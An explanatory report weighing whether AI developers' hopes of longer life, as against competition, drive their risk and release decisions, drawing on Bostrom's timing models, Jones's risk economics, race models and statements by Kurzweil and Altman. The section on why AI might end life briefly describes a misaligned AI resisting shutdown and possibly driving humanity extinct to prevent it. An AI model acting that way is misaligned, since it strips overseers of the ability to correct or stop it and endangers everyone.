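# Do Hopes of Living Longer Shape AI Developers' Risk Decisions? The Evidence

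## The claim, the people and the decisions in question

Several of the people who run leading AI companies expect AI to cure most diseases, and some expect it to slow or end ageing. Several have also said that AI could wipe out humanity. Their companies repeatedly have to decide when to release a new model and how much money and staff to spend on making it safe. Both are risk decisions, meaning choices that change the chance of serious harm from AI.

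Critics suspect that the hope of living longer influences AI leaders' decisions about risk. Someone who expects to die in thirty or forty years, and who believes that advanced AI would end ageing, has a great deal to lose by waiting. Such a person might accept a chance of catastrophe that they would otherwise refuse, and so release models sooner, or spend less on safety, than a rival without that hope. This is a claim about causes, so proving it takes more than showing that AI leaders would like to live longer, as most people would.

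### Who makes the claim

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025), describes the people who await the "Singularity", the moment when machines that design better machines transform life beyond recognition. Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, writes that of all the things they look forward to, they keep coming back to the end of death. His main case is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who joined Google in 2012. In an interview with Justin Hendrix (2025), *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, Becker said that tech leaders who hold these beliefs feel free of legal, ethical and biological limits: "They don't even have to worry about death once the AI shows up."

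Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, put the ideological explanation into academic form in their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the movements to transhumanism, the project of using technology to move beyond the human body, and through it to twentieth-century eugenics. According to a summary of the paper by Jaiswal (2025), they hold that these ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do any mental work a person can), though not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to them. In a later reference article, *TESCREAL*, Torres writes that adherents think utopia is probably out of reach without AGI, so humanity must build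 it as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it.

Gebru and Torres draw on the writings of leading figures, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. The funding evidence is the most concrete. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper closely, reports that Demis Hassabis secured early funding for DeepMind from the investor Peter Thiel, at Thiel's mansion, after the 2010 Singularity Summit. It also reports that $500 million of the $704 million Anthropic raised within its first year came from Sam Bankman-Fried's firms. Facts like these help explain how the companies got started, but not why any of them released a model when it did.

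Becker himself gives a reason to doubt that the hope has much influence on decisions. In Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, he says tech leaders accept such ideas because the ideas give them excuses to do and say what they already want to. If he is right, a leader who lost all hope of long life would carry on much as before. The article does describe the whole vision as a sales pitch driven by fear of death, but that is the interviewer's summary of Becker's view.

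### Who explains the race by money and power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who opposes building AGI, writes in *Keep the Future Human* that curiosity drove the field and academics led it until about 2020, when some of the world's largest companies took over. Aguirre thinks these companies want AGI because it could replace workers one for one. Wages make up a substantial part of a world economy of about 100 trillion dollars, so capturing even a fraction would bring in trillions a year. Governments fear that the first country to get AGI will gain a military lead that nobody else can close. None of these motives depends on a fear of death, but Aguirre also counts longer life among the aims that people pursuing superintelligence have but rarely state.

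In *Silicon Empires*, Nick Srnicek (2026) assigns each large company a strategy that suits its business: infrastructure for Amazon, the frontier for OpenAI, a conglomerate's approach for Google and openness for Meta. Two companies may therefore behave differently because they make their money differently, whatever their leaders hope. According to a review of the book in Public Seminar (2026), Srnicek also explains China's preference for spreading AI through industry over chasing breakthroughs largely by a shortage of computing power and advanced chips. The rest of the discussion uses "the competition explanation" for this family of views, which hold that rivals, investors and markets set the pace regardless of anyone's private wishes.

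Competition also affects how useful one person's caution seems. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes a mood of inevitability around AGI, in which people assume that if one company does not build it, another will. A chief executive who believes this can conclude that by holding back a model, the company would lose its lead without making anyone safer.

The two explanations may apply at different times. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Henry Farrell's (2025) review of Becker's book, draws on the sociologist Max Weber's argument that fear of damnation first drove Calvinists to work and save, which helped start modern capitalism. Farrell suggests that a quest for eternal life may likewise have led people to build models that would otherwise have looked too speculative and expensive, though he adds, "Perhaps not." If the parallel holds, there could be plenty of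 evidence of the hope in the founding of these companies and none in a release decision ten years later.

Farrell also shows how beliefs about AI and state rivalry reinforce each other. He reports, partly from off-the-record conversations, that prominent officials in the Biden administration expected self-improving AI soon, and that this expectation was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced chips. But an official can expect AGI soon without hoping that it will save his life, and only that hope is relevant to the critics' claim.

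Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* objects that Torres treats people who share premises as if they shared beliefs, and offers little evidence that the stranger ideas change anyone's conduct. Brennan gives the example of two men whom Gebru and Torres place in the same bundle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he thinks it will end in human extinction. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks delay kills sick and hungry people whom AI could have helped. Torres makes a similar point in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, which says that the accelerationists and the "doomers" share a vision of the future that includes immortality, but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everybody. So a hope of immortality cannot by itself determine how fast a person wants AI to advance. Yudkowsky wants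 to stop, but someone else with the same hope might want to hurry if they thought the risk of catastrophe was lower.

### The companies and who decides there

Someone's hope of living longer can affect an AI model's release date only if that person has the power to set the date. Five frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, matter most here.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its board was supposed to put safety and the interests of humanity first. Sam Altman is its chief executive. In November 2023 the board dismissed him for a reported lack of candour. He came back within days with Microsoft's support, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats. Since a restructuring in October 2025 a nonprofit foundation has controlled the business, and a safety committee of the board can halt a release.

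Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with the stated aim of taking AI risk more seriously. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and a trust whose members own no Anthropic shares can choose a majority of the board. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, belongs to Alphabet, so its large spending decisions go to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and finally to the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold most of the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive of Meta and holds a majority of its votes. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and controls it.

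A leader's private wish could therefore influence decisions most easily at Meta and xAI, where one man can settle a question alone. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, directors, investors or a parent company could stand in the way. The events of November 2023 also showed that formal authority over safety may have little effect once a large backer sides with the chief executive.

### Why AI might lengthen life, and why it might end it

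The most ordinary route to longer life is faster research. If an AI system can do the work of an excellent biologist, a company can run many copies at once. Farrell notes that Amodei writes of a "country of geniuses in a data center" and predicts that it will cure most cancers and double the human lifespan. Simulation could also help. The Week's *The billionaire-led quest for immortality* quotes Kurzweil's expectation that researchers will test medicines on a million simulated people instead of a few hundred real ones. Kurzweil's bolder ideas are tiny robots that repair the body from inside and brain scans that let a copy of the person live on in a computer.

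Kurzweil said in 2024 that diligent people would reach "longevity escape velocity" by about 2029. He uses the term for the point at which medical progress adds more than one year to a person's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes, so their expected remaining time grows. If progress adds less than a year, the person still runs out of time, but more slowly.

Whether a person is saved then depends on when the crossing comes. If medicine adds nothing before then, someone with 25 years left would live to see a crossing in 20 years but not one in 30. A ten-year pause for safety could therefore decide whether that person is saved, so someone who believes the crossing is coming could prefer faster AI development.

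Becker thinks much of this is fantasy. The chemist Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on molecular machines, told him that scaling factory machinery down to molecules is "never going to work". Whether Stoddart is right has little bearing on anyone's motives, since people act just as readily on mistaken hopes.

The danger comes from the same ability as the cures. A system that can run a research programme without supervision can also pursue plans that its makers never intended. In a 1965 passage that Becker quotes, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Researchers call a system "misaligned" when its goals differ from its makers' goals. Brennan explains that such a system would aim to avoid being switched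 off, and might drive humanity extinct to prevent it. Aguirre grants that cures and longer lives are very hard to argue against, but asks whether getting them sooner is worth the risk. A person's answer may differ depending on whether he is considering humanity or himself.

### Four motives that people run together

Kurzweil's life shows how hard it can be to tell the motives apart. His father died of a heart attack in 1970, aged 57, when Kurzweil was 22, and Kurzweil says that loss first drew him to the technologies of the future. He hopes to live indefinitely, and he also wants AI to build a likeness of his father from letters, DNA and other people's memories.

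The *survival motive* is a developer's wish for AI to arrive in time to lengthen his or her own life. The *legacy motive* is a wish to be remembered for having built it, or to live on through it. Becker told Truthdig that the ideology lets tech leaders see themselves as "the hero of the story of humanity", and The Week cites the BBC reporter Aleks Krotoski's similar view that billionaires expect glory for whoever delivers eternal life. The *bereavement motive* is a wish to spare others an illness or death like one in the developer's own family. The last motive is a general wish to cure disease. Aguirre attributes it to the academics who used to lead the field, who would mention new medicines when asked what AI was for.

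Two hypothetical cases help to tell these apart.

| Motive | Content if a rival gets there first? | Content if AI arrives just after one's own death? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Yes, if the treatment is available | No |
| Legacy | No | Partly, if the credit lasts |
| Bereavement | Yes | Yes, though later patients gain and earlier ones do not |
| General wish to cure disease | Yes | Yes, with the same regret |

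Bereavement and the general wish have similar entries in the table but differ in scope. A developer who lost a parent to one disease might be satisfied with a specialised medical system and not need AGI. All four motives can make a person impatient, so impatience alone is poor evidence of a survival motive. Someone who thinks about how many strangers die each day, for example, has a reason to hurry without any personal stake.

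### What the evidence would have to show

A hope of living longer can explain a risk decision only if four things are true of the person who made it. The person must hold the hope, expect AI to fulfil it within their lifetime, give it weight when deciding, and decide differently from how a competitor without the hope would in the same position.

The explanation fails if any of these conditions is not met. Kurzweil clearly meets the first two, but Becker's account doesn't show that he has a say over when Google releases a model. Musk, by his own account, doesn't meet the first. The Week quotes him saying in 2021 that it is important for people to die, because most of them never change their minds. He founded xAI two years later, so a person can join the AI race without a declared wish to live forever.

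| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements and biographies | That a person holds the hope and expects AI to fulfil it in time | Leaders also speak to investors and recruits |
| Second-hand accounts | That a person holds the hope; occasionally, that it carried weight | Witnesses guess at motives, and some bear grudges |
| Private emails, diaries and testimony | What carried weight at the time | Mostly public only where a dispute reached court |
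| Records of decisions | What a company did, and the reasons it gave | People may leave personal reasons out |
| Comparisons between developers | Whether leaders with the hope decide differently | Few companies, which differ in many other ways |
| Statistical studies | Whether age or a brush with death shifts forecasts or conduct on average | An average cannot settle any one leader's case |

Investigators can use a formal model to work out how much risk a person with a given hope of living longer ought to accept, and so know what to look for, but the model is not evidence that any actual person reasons that way.

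The hardest thing to establish is whether a leader who hopes to live longer decides differently from a competitor without that hope, because nobody can observe the same chief executive in the same market without it. The closest substitutes are to compare companies in similar financial positions whose leaders want different things, and to study executives whose life expectancy suddenly changes.

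## What a hope of living longer would predict, and what competition would predict

Someone whose main goal is to live until AI cures ageing has to decide how much danger to accept and how long to wait for a safer system. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom analyses both decisions for people now alive. He introduced many readers to the idea of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, and to the risk that it could destroy humanity.

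The paper takes a *person-affecting view*, which counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist anyway. The survival motive is narrower, since it concerns only one existing person, but the same arithmetic applies. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying on the table but will die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and without superintelligence those deaths would continue.

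### How much risk is worth taking

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Let L0 be the number of years a person can expect to live without it, and L1 the number they can expect if the launch goes well. Let p be the catastrophe risk, the probability that advanced AI kills all or most people (in this simple case, everyone at once). Launching gives L1 years with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, which averages (1 − p) × L1. That is more than L0 whenever

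p < 1 − L0/L1.

For L0, Bostrom uses 40 years, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus the age of the typical living person. For L1, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching would then lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

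The 1,400 years account for nearly all of this. If AI added only 20 years, making L1 60, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good, because each later year would count double. Two company leaders with an equally strong wish to live could therefore accept very different risks, depending on what they think AI can do about ageing.

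With 1,400 years at stake, though, age makes almost no difference. The limit on acceptable risk is 99% for someone with 12 years left and 96% for someone with 60, so by this rule nearly everyone should gamble. But no AI company has to choose between building now and never building, and the result changes a good deal when waiting is an option.

### How long to wait

In the paper's second model, safety research lowers the catastrophe risk by a fixed fraction each year. People die of ordinary causes at a rate of 2.5% a year, which gives them an average of 40 more years. Someone who waits must survive both the wait and the launch. The best time to launch is when waiting slightly longer would raise the risk of ordinary death by as much as it would lower the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

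Bostrom gives a formula for that moment. With m0 and m1 as the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r as the rate at which the catastrophe risk falls, the time to launch is when the risk has dropped to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Cut in catastrophe risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | None | 50% |
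| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best wait is longest when safety research moves at a moderate pace. Very fast research makes a short wait sufficient, and if research is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. A lower starting risk also shortens the best wait. If the risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 5% a year, the best choice is to launch at once.

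Bostrom then adds that people should wait longer if they value each year 3% less than the one before. At 10%, they would launch at a risk of about 15% instead of 19%. People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, which favours caution too, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. With either change, long waits still generally make sense only when the risk starts very high and safety research moves at a moderate speed.

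A more important change splits the wait into the time until a company can build AGI and any pause between then and full deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. He supposes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. He concludes that under many assumptions the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

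A leader who strongly hopes to live longer might hurry the research and still hold back a finished model, so a cautious release doesn't show that the leader lacks that hope.

### Why the same hope can favour delay

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is a world average, and an individual's may be very different. A one-year version of the calculation shows how much this matters. Let m be a person's chance of dying in the coming year, and d the number of percentage points by which a year of safety work cuts the catastrophe risk.

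If the launch happens now, the person survives it with probability 1 − p. If it happens in a year, they must first live through the year, which has probability 1 − m, and then survive a launch whose risk has fallen to p − d. Their chance of surviving both is (1 − m)(1 − p + d). Waiting is better when this exceeds 1 − p, which means when

d > m(1 − p)/(1 − m).

The rule leaves out the ordinary year of life enjoyed while waiting, which is trivial beside 1,400 years. If AI extended life only modestly, that year would matter more and strengthen the case for waiting.

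For illustration, a healthy person of about 40 in a rich country has roughly a 0.2% chance of dying in a given year, and someone of about 75 has roughly a 3% chance. If the catastrophe risk is 20% and a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, or 2 percentage points, the 40-year-old should wait, because they need a cut of only 0.16 points to make the year worthwhile. The 75-year-old should launch, because they need a cut of about 2.5 points.

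The 40-year-old can repeat the calculation every year. If the risk keeps falling by a tenth annually and their own death rate doubles every eight years, roughly as it does in adults, they should wait 13 years, until they are 53 and the catastrophe risk is about 5%. They want to live for centuries as much as the 75-year-old does, and they wait because a catastrophe at 40 would take away that chance.

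So a survival motive doesn't always push a person to hurry. A critic who says it makes a healthy, middle-aged founder rash is right only if something else is also true of that founder. He might think the danger is already small. If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, cutting it by a tenth removes only 0.1 percentage points, and even the 40-year-old should launch. He might think safety work achieves almost nothing. Or he might hope to extend the life of someone with fewer years left, such as a parent aged 75.

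Bostrom also argues that old, sick, poor and unhappy people should want AGI sooner than healthy and comfortable people, because they have less to lose and less time left to wait. He considers a world in which the people who control deployment are always fairly young and healthy, and so keep postponing it, but he expects competition to prevent that. Among the private reasons someone might have for speeding up AGI, he lists glory, profit and influence, none of which requires a wish to live longer.

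Haggstrom shows in *Full speed ahead!* how concern for one's own survival can lead to caution. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe could kill him before he reaches 65.

### Objections to the calculation

When Bostrom posted his paper on the forum LessWrong as *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one reader objected to a footnote that lets p stand for the share of humanity a launch kills, as well as for the chance that it kills everyone. On that reading, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years would be acceptable under the simple rule. The reader thought almost everyone would find this horrible. Yet the original gamble, a 97% chance that everyone dies, looks worse to anyone who cares at all about the future, because a surviving 3% could have descendants.

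Bostrom replied that the simple rule is only a test of whether a launch raises life expectancy, and that passing it doesn't make the risk acceptable. The later models exist because the simple one leaves so much out. He also thought there might be a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and letting technology advance, even if the numbers matched. The reader answered that the best launch in the later models also tends to come while the risk is high. The table above supports this, since with a 5% yearly cut, the best launch still carries a 32% chance of killing everyone.

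Other readers objected that, besides a long life for themselves, people want their children to live happily and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that concern for one's children favours a later launch, but pointed out that concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He had left the question of humanity's long-term future to separate work. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible mixture of values.

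Even a small concern for the future makes a large difference. One reader suggested a test in which people give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, that sacrifice lengthens the wait from about 9 years to about 22 and halves the risk at launch, from 32% to 16%. A leader who wants to live for centuries but also cares moderately about what comes after him could therefore behave quite cautiously.

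Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's people should agree before anyone takes such a step, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also calls the restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause", and thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for choosing to study that narrower question first. A LessWrong reader of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expected people to quote its surgery comparison as a reason to speed up, even though Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

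These are mostly objections to acting on the calculation, and people may act on it anyway. The argument has reached the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in his newsletter, Import AI, in February 2026. That doesn't mean he endorses it, and nothing in the summary connects it to a decision at Anthropic.

### Longer life compared with more money

Wealth is the obvious alternative to longer life as a reason to accept risk from AI. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has calculated how much risk each would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The highest acceptable risk is the level at which people are, on average, as well off with AI as without it.

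The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists measure with γ (gamma). When γ is close to 1, large gains in wealth still improve wellbeing, but when it is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and someone who is already comfortable gains little from becoming many times richer. Jones runs the model once with growth alone and once with AI also cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

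| γ | Acceptable risk for faster growth alone | Acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2, even infinite consumption starting immediately would justify a risk of only 7.1%. That limit doesn't apply to longer life. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of being alive.

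Openly accepting a high risk of catastrophe is one possible sign of the survival motive. If γ is 2 or 3, economic growth could hardly justify a 20% chance of catastrophe, but the expectation of a much longer life could. A leader who expects a rival to build the same system anyway could also justify that risk, so we can't infer the survival motive from risk tolerance without knowing what the person thinks would happen if they stopped.

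Jones also finds that caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, giving later years more weight lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect mortality, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves mortality, because future generations would live longer too. In the model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones concedes that many people feel otherwise, as the LessWrong reader did, and that their limits might be lower.

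The wish to live also gives people a reason to pay for safety. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the value of roughly $10 million that American regulators place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person. In his main case, which gives no weight to future generations, the best level of spending on reducing the risk is 15.8% of national income every year for a decade. The average across ten million simulations with different assumptions is 8.1%, although the best level is zero in a third of them because the risk is tiny or the spending does little good. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending against catastrophes, without appealing to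 the distant future.

By Jones's calculation, a leader who hopes to live for centuries has a selfish reason to spend heavily on safety. But that calculation is for a whole society. A company that pays for safety bears the full cost while everyone else shares the benefit, and it may lose ground to a rival that spends less.

### Why rivals cut back on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which nobody's lifespan plays any part. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

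A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth e, but only if the AI works, so the team gains ε × s × e/μ. The cost is an extra probability ε of disaster, and the team causes that disaster only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

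s = μ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

Teams choose less safety when they have more rivals, because each is less likely to win and so less likely to be the one whose shortcuts cause the disaster. The advantage from a shortcut stays the same. With μ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and five teams face a 60% chance of disaster.

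More rivals don't always add danger. When each team knows its own capability but not the others', and capability matters much more than shortcuts, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team seldom wins against many opponents. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. It can be more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability than to know nobody's. With μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster with two teams is 67% if they know both capabilities and 50% if they know neither, because a leader with a close rival can't take precautions without risking its lead. AI companies that publish test scores show one another how close the race is.

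In this model, leaders' motives affect the race through enmity (e), which is how much each leader minds a rival winning. A leader who only wants to survive doesn't mind who finds the cure, so his e would be close to 0 and he would choose complete safety. A leader with a strong legacy motive would have an e close to 1, which makes the race more dangerous. But the model leaves out time, so it can't represent an old leader's fear that the cure will come too late for him, whoever finds it.

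In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research would extend that to 69 months. If only one company slows down, the others slow down only partly, and most of the danger remains.

The 18 months carry an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan calculates that, at that speed, each extra month would reduce the accumulated danger by 8.3%. Ordinary impatience for profit accounts for only 0.25% a month. In a three-way race this triples to 0.75%, because each company counts only a third of the danger its speed adds. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership, and sets the strength of that contest at whatever value makes up the difference. The remainder could therefore include some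 other motive for haste.

A leader's own mortality would fill very little of it. A 3% yearly chance of dying is about 0.25% a month, so if it worked like impatience for profit, it would add 0.75% and bring the total to 1.5%. For the 40-year-old, it would add about 0.05%. On these figures, neither leader should want to race so fast just to stay alive. But the figures describe an invented scenario, and a leader who thinks the danger is far below 75% would see much less value in each month of delay.

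People also race when winning would not lengthen their lives. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

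The researchers' two preregistered predictions failed. Players at 90% were no more careful than players at 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had just made one, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after the original predictions had failed, so the patterns need confirmation. The players weren't executives, and they risked their own winnings, not other people's lives. Still, they often chose unsafe development even though the game offered no hope of a longer life.

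### Where the two explanations differ

Many observations fit both explanations. A leader might rush a release out of fear of dying too soon or out of fear of losing customers. A few observations would be more useful because the two explanations predict different results for them.

Age distinguishes the two motives most clearly. If the survival motive matters, leaders should grow less willing to wait as they get older, and a serious diagnosis should change their behaviour suddenly. Competition is no reason to expect either change. A leader's response to a rival's release is nearly as useful for telling the motives apart. A leader who only wants the cure to arrive can relax when another company gets closer to it, unless he thinks that company's system is dangerous, while one who wants to win has to speed up.

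The two explanations also predict different responses to a proposal that everyone slow down together. A leader who was hurrying only because he feared losing to rivals should accept it if he trusts them to comply. An old leader hoping for a cure should resist, because a joint pause delays the cure just as much as a pause by his own company. A healthy 40-year-old with the same hope might well agree. The calls to slow down that AI leaders made in 2026 therefore count against the simple explanation that leaders are rushing only to save their own lives, but they don't show that those leaders have no survival motive.

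The last observation is how leaders spend their own money. Bostrom writes in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that progress in longevity medicine would make it reasonable to wait longer for AGI. In one of his examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for AGI at a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today. A leader who badly wants to live should therefore support research on ageing that doesn't depend on AGI. Such gifts can show that he hopes to live longer, but they also give him a reason to be patient about AI.

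| Observation | If the survival motive drives decisions | If competition drives decisions | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of age or illness | Older or sicker leaders accept more risk to get AGI sooner | No effect once market position is the same | Older leaders may run different kinds of company |
| A rival releases a stronger model | Less need to hurry, if the rival seems safe | Faster releases, especially from a company that has fallen behind | A leader may hurry because he distrusts the rival's safety |
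| Everyone offers to slow down | Old or ill leaders refuse; younger ones may accept | Leaders accept if they trust rivals to comply | Agreeing in public costs little, and a company that is behind may want time to catch up |
| Personal money for health research | Large gifts for work on ageing, including work that doesn't need AGI | No particular pattern | Bereavement, a general wish to cure disease, or a business interest could explain the same gifts |

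## What AI leaders say about death, cures and legacy

AI leaders' public statements are better evidence of what they hope for than of how much those hopes affected their decisions. The most useful statements are the few that connect death or disease to how fast AI should advance or how much danger is acceptable.

### Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil is the most explicit about hoping to live longer. In June 2024 he told the Guardian that his first plan was to stay alive until longevity escape velocity, that he took about 80 pills a day, and that his fallback was to have himself frozen. He turned 78 in February 2026 and will be about 81 in 2029, when he forecasts that point will come. If it came even a few years later, he could die before it arrived.

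Kurzweil also declined to sign a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He said that the threshold was too vague and that anyone who paused could fall behind companies or countries that refused. He added that AI had great benefits to offer, and named medicine first. His refusal fits the survival motive, but he didn't mention his own lifespan, and people who care only about competition also worry about falling behind.

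He doesn't set release policy at any frontier developer. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) introduces him as a futurist, a researcher and an adviser to Subsense, a company that works on connecting brains to computers. In it, he describes putting language and purpose into machines as "a way of us expanding who we are". His hope may have influenced people who run AI companies, but it can't explain release dates he didn't help choose.

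### Sam Altman

Altman's best-known remark about death is from March 2018, when he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups. He told MIT Technology Review, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud." Donnelly (2018), in *Nectome Wants to Preserve Your Brain for Decades*, reported that he was one of 25 customers of Nectome, a startup that charged $10,000 for a place on its list. Nectome planned to pump embalming fluid through the arteries of terminally ill people while they were alive under anaesthetic. This would kill them but preserve their brains in fine detail, in the hope that someone could later upload the contents to a computer.

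The remark expresses a survival motive, but the deposit was a small commitment. *Sam Altman Among 25 People on Waitlist for 'Fatal' Brain Preservation* (IBTimes UK) reported that it was refundable, and *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018) noted that Nectome didn't yet have a storage service to sell. Altman may also have been partly supporting a company backed by his firm, Y Combinator.

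Altman put far more money into Retro Biosciences, a company that wants to add ten years to the healthy human lifespan. *The tech mogul who gave the world ChatGPT is investing $180 million* (Prakash, 2023) reported that he supplied all of its initial $180 million in 2021. In the same year he put $375 million into Helion Energy, which is trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. He said that the two investments took "all my liquid net worth". About a third of the money went to longevity and the rest to fusion, which wouldn't lengthen his life.

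Altman also took the initiative in funding Retro. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, writes that he became interested in experiments on diluting blood plasma and asked to fund Joe Betts-LaCroix, a biotech entrepreneur, to pursue them. Betts-LaCroix was already planning a company with other aims, and Altman suggested that he start a single company to do all of it at once. Greenfield (2025) reported in *Sam Altman-backed AI biotech announces $1 billion for its lofty goal* that Altman later agreed to invest again, in a round that Retro hoped would reach $1 billion.

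Altman's reasons were partly personal. "I hope to use a Retro therapy someday," he said in 2023, a remark repeated in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Founder Sam Altman Invests $180 Million in Life-Extension Startup*. He explained more fully in a CNN interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, apparently recorded in autumn 2025 (Swisher, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035*). When she asked whether he wanted to live longer or was interested in science fiction, he answered "kind of all of the above". But he spent more time on a general wish to cure disease. Someone had told him that most diseases are diseases of age, so he thought that keeping people's bodies younger might do more good than fighting one illness after another.

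Altman told Swisher that Retro wouldn't make anyone live forever. He said its treatments might not lengthen life at all, but could give people ten more healthy years. A hope that modest justifies much less risk than a hope of living for centuries. Suppose a 40-year-old expects 40 more years and thinks AI would add ten. Under Bostrom's simple choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe is 1 − 40/50, or 20%, instead of about 97%. The extra years would also come at the end of life, so this person would lose little by waiting a few years for a safer system. Altman's own limit might be higher, since he told Swisher that he assumed he would live "much longer than 80 if things go well".

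By then he no longer expected to upload his brain. He told Swisher that he was very sceptical of the idea and worried that someone might mistreat his copy in a simulation for all eternity. He hoped to die quickly and painlessly, perhaps in his sleep, when he was very old. In October 2025 he told Mathias Döpfner, the chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer, that "forever seems like a long time" and that progress "requires death and turnover and new people". Windows Central's *Forever seems like a long time* reports the conversation.

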